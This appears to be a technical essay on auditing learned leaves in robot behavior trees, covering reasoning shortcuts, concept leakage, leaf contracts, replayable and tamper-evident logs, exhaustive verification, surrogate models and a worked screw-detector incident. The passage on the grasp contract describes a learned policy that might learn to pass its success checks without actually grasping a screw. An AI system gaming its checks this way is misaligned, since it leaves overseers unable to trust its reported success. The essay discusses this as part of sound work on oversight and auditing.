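The car can face four situations: no pedestrian and no red light, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. The network must report the first one correctly, because any other report would make the car stop. It can report each of the other three as any of those three, since they all lead to stopping. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to drive perfectly, and 26 of them get at least one concept wrong. More driving data wouldn't help, because the count already assumes that the training data contain all four situations.

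A network can be designed so that its report about pedestrians depends only on pedestrians and its report about lights only on lights. Only the correct one of the 27 then remains. In the group's experiments on simple tasks with complete data, between 83% and 100% of the well-trained networks had learned a shortcut, but none had once the researchers separated the concepts in this way.

Separation wasn't enough when the training data had gaps. One task was to add two handwritten digits, but the system trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits, so it could mix up the even and odd digits and still get the sums right. The group also used real driving scenes with 21 concepts. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and account for both misses and false alarms. Only the two driving rows are directly comparable, because the digit and driving systems used different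 methods.

| Task | Score for final answers | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with concepts marked in the training data | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Marking the concepts made them much more accurate but made the driving decisions slightly worse, so a developer who looked only at the decisions would have preferred the system with the less accurate concepts.

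*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, nobody can determine the right concepts from the final answers alone. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. If the only rule is that two digits must add up to 3, a network can swap 1 and 2 without breaking it. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a single labeled picture of each digit can be enough to prevent this swap. So few labels can work when examples of a concept resemble each other, as handwritten digits do, but pedestrians vary much more and may need more labels.

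*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and suggests that people overlook the problem because a symbol in ordinary logic programming means what the programmer uses it to mean, and they expect the same of symbols that a network fills in. The paper also notes that wrong concepts undermine formal verification. A program may prove that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof doesn't protect pedestrians whom the network reports as something else. The proofs about drones described earlier avoid this problem because the drone's network reads exact grid positions, not pictures.

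A behavior tree could have the same kind of symmetry. Suppose the screw robot calls the technician if "Tray empty?" or "Lamp broken?" returns Success, and both conditions learn only from whether the call turned out to be justified. The two conditions could swap meanings without changing when the robot calls. The log would then record a broken lamp whenever the tray was empty. If an engineer later added a rule to switch on a spare lamp when "Lamp broken?" returns Success, the robot would respond to an empty tray by switching on the spare lamp and waiting.

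### What else a named output can carry

Even if a named output matches its label, other parts of the system may use it for something else. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the probability that a picture showed a 4 and the probability that it showed a 5. They gave it only pictures of other digits, so the right answer was always no. A second network, given just these two probabilities, should have been right half the time about whether the digit was odd or even, but it was right 69% of the time.

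The two probabilities were low for every picture, but they varied with the digit's shape, and the second network used that variation. Someone reading a diagram of the system would see "is 4" and "is 5" leading to "is even" and might conclude that the decision depends on whether the digit is a 4 or a 5, although no picture contained either digit.

The effect was stronger when the named concepts left out something the task required. In another test, the right answer depended on three independent facts, and the system had named outputs for only two. A network that received the true values of those two facts scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The full system, whose parts learned together, scored 0.999 because it passed information about the missing fact through the outputs named after the other two.

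A condition in a behavior tree returns only Success or Failure, so it can carry far less information than a probability, but it may still carry some that was unintended. Mahinpei and colleagues sorted pictures of digits using 100 random yes-or-no tests that had no meaning to a person. From the results, a network could tell odd from even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% when it received probabilities. Leaves can also bypass statuses by using the blackboard. If the screw detector writes its confidence there and the grasping policy reads it, the policy may learn that a confidence of 0.7 usually means a screw standing on its head. It would then be using an entry called "screw confidence" as a measure of angle.

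Researchers disagree about whether this leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some of it is harmless and even necessary, because people rarely name every concept a task requires, and a system limited to an incomplete list will perform badly. In 2025, two groups proposed ways to estimate leakage, but Espinosa Zarlenga considers the evidence that it makes systems less interpretable often inconclusive, partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers to test whether a system's answers improve when a person corrects its concepts, and finds that leaky systems can pass this test if their training prepares them for it.

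That seems right as engineering advice. The grasping policy may well drop fewer screws if it can use the detector's confidence, and a factory would be foolish to forbid this just to keep the diagram tidy. But an auditor investigating a failed grasp needs to know that the confidence value carries more information than its name suggests. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that people can't fully reconstruct the reasoning of a system with leakage from its concepts, but replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, they couldn't do so without leakage either.

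### Conditions in plain English

None of the experiments on modules and concepts used a behavior tree. Wake and colleagues tested one with learned conditions, on the café robot whose conditions are ordinary sentences. They wanted to show that the system worked, but their results include a small test of whether a condition does what its label says.

The robot had to throw away two cups from a table, one containing coffee and one empty. It had to pour any liquid into a bucket first, so the tree included a check with the text "cup contains liquid". GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, used the robot's camera image to judge whether this was true.

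| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model generated a valid tree | 10 of 10 |
| The robot removed all the cups from the table | 10 of 10 |
| It chose the right branch for each cup | 8 of 10 |
| All the cups ended up in the trash | 10 of 10 |

In both of the failed runs, GPT-4o judged that the empty cup, which had a slight coffee stain, contained liquid, and the robot tried to pour it out. Wake and colleagues note that nothing blocked the camera's view and that a person could have judged the picture correctly. Anyone who checked only the table and the trash afterwards would have counted ten successes. The mistake delayed the robot by a few seconds, but if the model had mistaken a full cup for an empty one, the robot would have thrown coffee into the trash.

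Ten runs are too few to estimate the error rate reliably. With 8 successes out of 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might well recognize a coffee stain.

A better model still wouldn't settle what "Cup contains liquid" means. The label is easy to read, and a reviewer would probably approve it without a second thought, but it leaves open whether a few drops at the bottom of a cup count. In an example from Wake and colleagues, GPT-4o detected some residue in a cup but answered No because there was no "significant" liquid. That threshold is sensible, but it came from the model. The designer never specified how much liquid counts, and the tree doesn't show it. If the café switched to another model, the threshold might change without any change to the tree's wording.

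The software also inserts the sentence in the tree into a longer prompt before sending it to the model. That prompt describes the model as a helper for visually impaired users, asks for a Yes or No with a short reason, and says the model is "a five-time world champion in this game". The tree doesn't show any of this added text, which could affect the answers.

The café robot relies on the same kind of judgment to decide when it has finished. Its tree first checks a sentence describing the goal, such as "The table is clear of cups", and the robot keeps working until GPT-4o judges the sentence true. If GPT-4o misses a cup, the tree returns Success and the robot stops. Wake and colleagues suggest adding other object-recognition models to make these checks more reliable. This would help most if those models made different mistakes from GPT-4o.

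### What testing a label can establish

An engineer could reasonably reply that all this only shows that people should test their labels. She can put screws in some trays, leave others empty, and compare the detector's output with what she put in each tray. If the detector does well, its label is justified. The label on a hand-written leaf may also rest on testing, since nobody can tell from a gripper sensor's code how often the sensor sticks. There may even be more reason to trust the label on a thoroughly tested network than the label on an untested sensor.

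Research on modules and concepts supports checking each named part by itself. Subramanian and colleagues needed only 536 examples to discover that the "find" module wasn't finding things. A few pictures of pedestrians at green lights would expose a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. Neither fault is visible in the final results, but both are obvious once someone checks the part separately.

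For the same reason, a success rate for the whole system can't replace such a test. Chekam and colleagues, whose robots use learned perception to follow people and recognize gestures, report an average accuracy of about 94% from understanding a command to executing it. That figure is useful to a buyer, but no one can tell from it how often the robot follows the wrong person.

The engineer must write her notes without seeing the detector's answers, or she would tend to agree with them when a picture is unclear. She also has to decide what the label means. Suppose a screw lies under a rag and the detector returns Failure. That is correct if the label means that the camera can see a screw, but wrong if it means that there is a screw in the tray. The technician who gets called out probably cares more about whether there is a screw in the tray.

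If the engineer tests 500 trays with a screw and 500 without, and the detector misses 25 screws and reports 50 that aren't there, she can conclude that it misses roughly 3% to 7% of screws and falsely reports one in roughly 8% to 13% of trays without a screw. An auditor who also knows the share of attempts in which the tray contains a screw can use these rates to work out how far to trust each line of the log, but not to identify which lines are wrong.

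The café robot is harder to test because its conditions don't exist until someone gives it a task. A developer can test how well GPT-4o judges "cup contains liquid", but the next customer's request may lead the model to write "The cookies are done". The robot will then act on a condition nobody has tested, and good results on the cup condition are weak evidence that the model will judge the new one correctly.

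The conclusions also hold only for trays like those in the test. The vial robot's image model made far more mistakes in the harder trials on the robot than on its test pictures. Subramanian and colleagues found that a single module, "find", scored 0.71 for dogs, which were common in the data, but 0.29 for a barbell, 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper, and 0.05 for a safety pin. Testing it only on dogs would have given good evidence for the label "find dogs" but almost none for the broader label "find".

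If the factory switches from shiny screws to black ones and the detector finds only 60% of them, it will return Failure in 450 of 1,000 attempts instead of 135. In 360 of those 450, or four out of five, there is a screw in the tray. The engineer's test results are still correct for shiny screws. The technician will notice that the robot calls her more often, and the log will show the increase in Failures. But the log would show the same number of Failures if the factory had kept the shiny screws and the tray had been empty in 47% of attempts. In that case, only about one Failure in seventeen would be a missed screw.

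## What further evidence makes a learned leaf auditable

Testing the screw detector on a thousand trays shows how often it is wrong, but an auditor who wants to know whether it was wrong on a particular attempt needs evidence from that attempt. She may also want to know why the detector gave its output, and what it would do with a tray unlike any in the test. These questions require different kinds of evidence, and some kinds take much more effort to obtain than others.

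### A contract for each leaf

A leaf contract is a written statement of what a leaf may read, when it may start, what counts as success and how long it may take. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents*, use contracts to stop a language model from writing trees that a robot can't run. Their contract lists each skill's parameters and the conditions under which it succeeds, fails or keeps running, and the robot's software rejects any tree that doesn't fit. If screws weigh 4 grams each, a contract for the screw robot's grasp could look like this:

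```
Grasp screw (policy version 12)

Reads           camera image, joint positions, gripper sensor
Writes          number of the chosen grasp (1 to 8)
May start if    the gripper is empty and "Screw visible?" returned
                Success less than 1 second ago
At every tick   no hand in the tray, force below 20 newtons
Running         while the arm is moving
Success         motion complete, gripper 10 cm above the tray
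Failure         motion incomplete, or a limit exceeded
Time limit      5 seconds
Checked by      tray scale: 3 to 5 grams lighter than before
```

Ordinary code can enforce the start conditions and limits. In *BT-Agent* (2026), the software checks a skill's preconditions before the skill starts, then checks elapsed time and other limits at every tick. How quickly the arm stops after a failed check still depends on its controller.

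The last line of this contract, the scale check, is the most useful for an audit because the scale played no part in the training. "Success" means only that the arm has finished moving. "Screw held?" adds a check by the gripper sensor, which the policy may have learned to trigger by pinching the edge of the tray. If the gripper lifts the tray by its edge, the scale reading drops by far more than 5 grams, and if the tray is too heavy to lift, the gripper never reaches the required height. A screw flicked onto the floor would also make the tray 4 grams lighter, but the gripper sensor would then find nothing between the fingers. If an engineer later adds the scale reading to the reward, the policy may learn to pass both checks without picking up a screw.

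Other recent systems also require more than a closed gripper as proof of a grasp. *ETA* (2026) describes checking whether the object moves with the gripper and whether its old place is now empty. *Real2Gym* (2026) requires checking both the camera images and the gripper's reported state before lifting. *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) has a separate result, "unverified", for missing or contradictory evidence. Behavior trees have no such status, so the screw robot would have to write "unverified" to the blackboard and log that entry.

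A contract mainly helps an auditor decide whether the behavior met its specification, because it provides one that doesn't merely restate the tree. The auditor can also use it with the scale to identify which component was responsible when only "Screw held?" returns Failure. If the tray was empty beforehand, the detector was wrong, and if it contained screws, the grasp failed. The contract doesn't show why the policy missed or how the policy would handle a new kind of screw.

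Weighing the result of each grasp requires a scale, some of an engineer's time, and a delay while the scale settles. If the robot attempts a grasp every ten seconds around the clock and the scale takes half a second to settle each time, the robot loses about an hour a day.

A contract can't catch a failure if nobody wrote a condition for it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a system for simulating and scoring factory robot tasks, warns that a pass reflects only the conditions in its code and may miss defects in how a robot places an object. The success checks also need tests. Those in *HolidayFactory 1.0* were tested on cases that included 32 scripted movements with known outcomes, and the developers had to correct false "start" events that occurred while objects were in transit.

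Passing a contract check before a task is also weak evidence that the task will succeed. Salfity and colleagues gave 50 simulated tasks to the smaller of their two language models, without templates for common tree structures. The model eventually produced a valid tree for all 50, but only 25 of the trees carried out the instruction. Fifteen failed while running. The other ten ran to the end without an error but didn't achieve the goal, which is the kind of failure an auditor could most easily overlook.

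### Logs that an auditor can replay

Many robots log only node statuses. The standard logger in Nav2, the navigation system for ROS, records the time of each change, the node's name and ID, and its previous and current status. *bt_file_logger_v2.h File Reference* (Faconti, 2025) describes a logger that also saves the tree, so an auditor at least knows which tree was running, but she can't rerun the detector from either log.

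To make a learned leaf auditable, the robot has to save the exact image the network received, the model's version and confidence, and any random seed it used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which mainly concerns software agents, similarly recommends storing complete inputs and outputs for every component, with timestamps and model identifiers.

The picture is the most useful part of the log. A person can look at it and see whether there was a screw, which error rates can't show for an individual case. An engineer can also run the same version of the learned component again to confirm the result, try an older version, or change the picture and see what happens. The log therefore helps identify the responsible component and allows experiments on why it gave that result.

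Storage depends on how much of the camera's output the robot keeps. Take a color camera with 640 by 480 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 30 pictures a second. One uncompressed picture takes 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 bytes. A line in the status log takes about 20 bytes if it holds a time, a duration, a node ID and a status in the formats that ROS documents, and an attempt produces at most 11 lines in the earlier example. At one attempt every ten seconds, with each grasp lasting two seconds, the daily totals are roughly these:

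| What the robot saves | Storage per day |
|---|---|
| Statuses only | 2 megabytes |
| Statuses and the picture behind each detector result | 8 gigabytes |
| The same, plus video of every grasp | 420 gigabytes |
| All video | 2.4 terabytes |

Saving one picture per attempt takes little storage. Replaying the grasping policy requires much more, because the policy reads new pictures throughout the movement. Ordinary video compression would reduce the storage needed, but it alters the pixels, and a detector close to its threshold might then return a different result. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recordings that are "ideally lossless" for this kind of later analysis.

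The factory could reduce storage by keeping everything for a limited time and extending that time after an incident, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests. This is better than saving pictures only when the detector returns Failure, which would take about 1 gigabyte a day but leave the auditor with no pictures of the empty trays in which the detector reported a screw. The legal logging duties described earlier may set a minimum retention period.

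A saved seed doesn't guarantee an exact replay. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot benchmark, LIBERO, where one version of the underlying software places some objects using a random generator that ignores the seed, so two runs with the same seed can start from different scenes. To avoid this, the paper's replay tool records the objects' positions and restores them.

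A model that runs on another company's servers can give a different output the next time it receives the same input. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) handles this by saving each response and reusing it during replay. On the café robot, that would reproduce what the robot did after GPT-4o classified a stained cup as containing liquid. It wouldn't show whether GPT-4o would classify the cup the same way again, or how it would classify a cleaner one.

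An independent auditor also has to trust that nobody has edited the log. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) adds a short code to each record, calculated from that record and the previous code, so a changed record no longer matches the codes that follow. Li's program detected all 412 corruptions introduced into logs of simulated robots, and the codes and other additions increased storage by only 1.72%. It also reproduced the final state exactly in all 103 episodes, but it did so by repeating the recorded updates rather than rerunning a neural network. A builder who controls the whole log could still change a record and recalculate every later code, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest code.

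### Checking every possible input

If a network is small enough, a computer can check everything that could happen, including events that no log has recorded yet. BehaVerify, the program that checked the two drones described earlier, does this with a table of the network's outputs, so the inputs must be whole numbers within fixed limits.

Suppose a new version of "Grasp screw" chose its grasp from three numbers, the screw's row, column and angle, each with ten possible values. BehaVerify could list the choice for all 1,000 combinations and, given a description of the path each grasp takes, check that none of them swings the arm beyond the tray. The proof would not show whether the numbers themselves were correct. If the detector supplied the wrong row, the arm would stay above the tray but miss the screw.

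Nobody can check the detector this way. Even a 100-by-100-pixel grayscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

Serbinowska and colleagues report the times for the small drone grid. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports larger tests, including a simplified version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

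| System | Input combinations per network | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, small grid | 10,000 | It never enters an obstacle | Proved in about 1 second |
| Drone, small grid | 10,000 | It always reaches a goal outside an obstacle | 9 seconds to prove for one network, 33 to disprove for the other |
| Drone, large grid | 6,250,000 | It never enters an obstacle | Proved in 29 seconds |
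| Drone, large grid | 6,250,000 | It always reaches a goal outside an obstacle | Stopped after an hour |
| Aircraft | 109,989 | Six statements about the next turn | Five true and one false, in 33 seconds |
| Aircraft | 456,775 | The same six statements | Stopped after 10 minutes |

The size of the network hardly affects the checking time, because the checking program uses only the table. In the 2025 experiments, calculating the network's arithmetic inside the checking program took about 53 seconds for a network with 100 neurons and 153 seconds for one with 300, while the table took less than a tenth of a second for either. But the number of combinations doesn't fully predict the difficulty. The aircraft system has five networks, each with its own table, and the researchers suspect that this made it harder to check than the large drone grid.

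Exhaustive checking is the best evidence here of what the system would do in cases nobody has seen, and it can prove that the behavior meets a specification. It doesn't explain why the network prefers one move to another, and the proof covers only the engineer's model of the world. In one test, the aircraft model calculated positions every six seconds, so the system could pass even if two planes collided between calculations. The researchers say this test can't support claims about the safety of the real system.

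BehaVerify also has symbolic modes, which write a network's layers as formulas instead of listing its inputs, but the 2026 experiments used only tables. The 2025 paper proposes that a specialized tool prove facts about the network and that BehaVerify use only those facts when it checks the tree. The network would then have a proven contract. For the detector, such a tool might prove that changing a particular picture's brightness by less than a certain amount never alters the result. This could reassure an auditor that the result was stable, but it wouldn't show that the detector had classified the picture correctly.

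### Simpler models that imitate the system

If a network is too complicated to read, an engineer can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it and use the surrogate for explanations. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, did something similar for the software that controls two unmanned boats. The software chooses among six behaviors, such as surveying an area or avoiding an obstacle.

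The group collected 5,056 examples from ten simulated missions. Each example paired five facts about the boat's situation with the behavior the boat chose. A small decision tree predicted the behavior correctly about 90% of the time, as often as a neural network did. In a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right in 99% of 1,331 cases. The trial was probably easier, since one of the behaviors that the tree had confused with others in simulation didn't occur. Another program turned each prediction, and the facts that contributed most to it, into a sentence.

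One of the four printed explanations is false. The boat was already surveying an area, but the surrogate predicted that it was still on its way, so the program produced "USV Philos is moving towards the objective area to perform a survey." An operator would have had no warning from that sentence or from the printed scores for how much each fact contributed, which are identical to those in another example where the prediction was correct.

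High average agreement between a surrogate and a learned component is weak evidence about a particular incident, because the two may disagree in the cases where something went wrong. Suppose an engineer trains a surrogate for the screw detector using readings from the tray scale, and it learns to predict Success whenever the tray contains a screw. Over 1,000 attempts, it agrees with the detector 945 times. The other 55 are the detector's 45 missed screws and 10 false reports, so the surrogate mispredicts the detector's output every time the detector is wrong. An auditor who investigates only the detector's mistakes would get no correct explanation from this surrogate, despite its 94.5% agreement.

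A surrogate may predict the incident correctly without relying on what caused it. For example, a lamp's reflection might hide the screws, and only the night shift might use the lamp. A surrogate whose inputs include the time but not the lighting could then predict the missed screws quite well, but its explanation would be the time of day rather than the reflection.

Gavriilidis and colleagues used a surrogate to imitate the selection of behaviors, which a behavior tree already makes readable. A surrogate would be more useful for explaining what happens inside a learned leaf, but only if its inputs were things people can name, such as lighting or the number of screws. Surrogates are quick to train once the data exist; the boats' decision tree took about 25 seconds. In an audit, a surrogate is best used to suggest reasons for a leaf's behavior and what might happen under other conditions. An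 engineer can then test those suggestions by running the real network.

### Explaining the network itself

One such test is to cover part of a saved picture, run the detector again and see how much its confidence changes. Repeating this across the picture gives a map of the areas that mattered. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a picture from the camera above needs 300 runs. An engineer can test a policy similarly, for example by moving the screw in the picture and seeing whether the policy chooses another grasp.

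LIME, the method behind the pizza explanations in HEXAR, also works by observing a model's outputs. It fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the original model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Other methods use the network's internal calculations. Love and colleagues cite work by Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2025) that explains how a robot chooses whom to address in a group conversation. The explanations use maps of the network's attention, the importance of its inputs and its confidence.

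Such maps can show where in a picture the important information was, which is often enough to notice that a detector relies on the tray's edge or a shadow. They don't show what the network identified that area as. Covering a patch with a gray square can also mislead, because the detector may not have been trained on pictures with gray squares, and its confidence may fall for that reason alone. An attention map doesn't require covering anything, but it doesn't prove that changing the highlighted area would change the result.

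HEXAR combines explanations of components with a robot's execution record. That record lists planned skills and their statuses rather than logging a behavior tree, but a tree's log could serve the same purpose. The program picked the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. Love and colleagues also tested a version that ran every explainer and had a language model combine the results. It still found the root cause in 92% of cases, but 32% of its explanations contained false statements, compared with 7% when the program chose a single explainer. In one case, the robot couldn't move because it was charging, but the combined explanation also reported a nonexistent fault in the plan. An execution record is therefore useful partly because it keeps out irrelevant explanations.

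This is encouraging, but none of HEXAR's five explainers examines the inside of a neural network that processes images or moves an arm. The pizza recommender is a decision tree. Love and colleagues suggest adding visual explanations, such as the boxes a detector draws around people, so their results don't yet show how well this approach would work for the screw detector.

### A call for help beside a full tray

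Suppose, again with invented details, that the screw robot sends a help message at three in the morning. The technician arrives at eight and finds the robot beside a full tray.

An auditor can tell from the tree only that one of the three leaves in the sequence returned Failure. The tray may also have been empty at three if the night shift refilled it later.

The statuses narrow down the cause. The log contains the familiar four lines that begin with a Failure from "Screw visible?". The arm never moved, so neither the grasping policy nor the gripper sensor was responsible. Given the earlier error rates, there is a one in three chance that the detector missed a screw. But we can't even tell from the statuses whether the detector ran, because a hidden "help requested" flag could have produced the same lines.

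The contract for "Grasp screw" requires a scale, and the robot also saves the scale's reading at the start of each attempt. At three o'clock, the tray held 400 grams, the weight of about 100 screws. Unless someone had left something else in the tray, the robot failed its requirement to pick up every screw, and the fault lies somewhere in the leaf "Screw visible?".

The replayable log contains a picture, so the detector did run. The picture shows a heap of screws with a bright reflection across it. Version 8 of the detector gave a confidence of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. An engineer reruns version 8 on the picture and gets 0.41 again. She then tries version 7, which the factory replaced two days earlier, and gets 0.93. With the old version, the robot would have attempted a grasp, though nobody can say whether it would have worked.

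Exhaustive checking can cover every status the detector might return, though not every picture it might receive. In BehaVerify, the engineer replaces the detector with a leaf that may return either Success or Failure, and proves that a Failure always leads to a call for help without the arm moving. A missed screw therefore results in an unnecessary call and some lost time. This proof holds for any version of the detector, but it doesn't show how often version 8 will miss a screw.

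The builder also has a surrogate for version 8 that uses the tray's weight, the average brightness of the picture and the time of day. It matches the detector's result in 97% of past attempts, but it predicts Success for this picture, so the auditor can't use it to explain the Failure.

Covering parts of the picture is more informative. When the engineer covers the reflection, the detector's confidence rises to 0.88, while patches of the same size elsewhere change it by no more than 0.05. To check that the patch itself isn't responsible, she photographs the same screws twice more. The confidence is 0.43 with the lamp on and 0.95 with it off. The auditor can now tell the technician that the detector missed the screws because of the lamp's reflection and would have found them with the lamp off. To learn why version 8 is more sensitive to reflections than version 7, she would have to ask the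 builder what changed in training.

The engineer still needs to know how often this will happen, so she photographs 500 trays of screws with the lamp on. Version 8 misses the screws in 150 of them. With the lamp off, it misses them in 20 of 500. The detector misses the screws in roughly 26% to 34% of trays under the lamp, so the factory has good reason to move the lamp or reinstall version 7.
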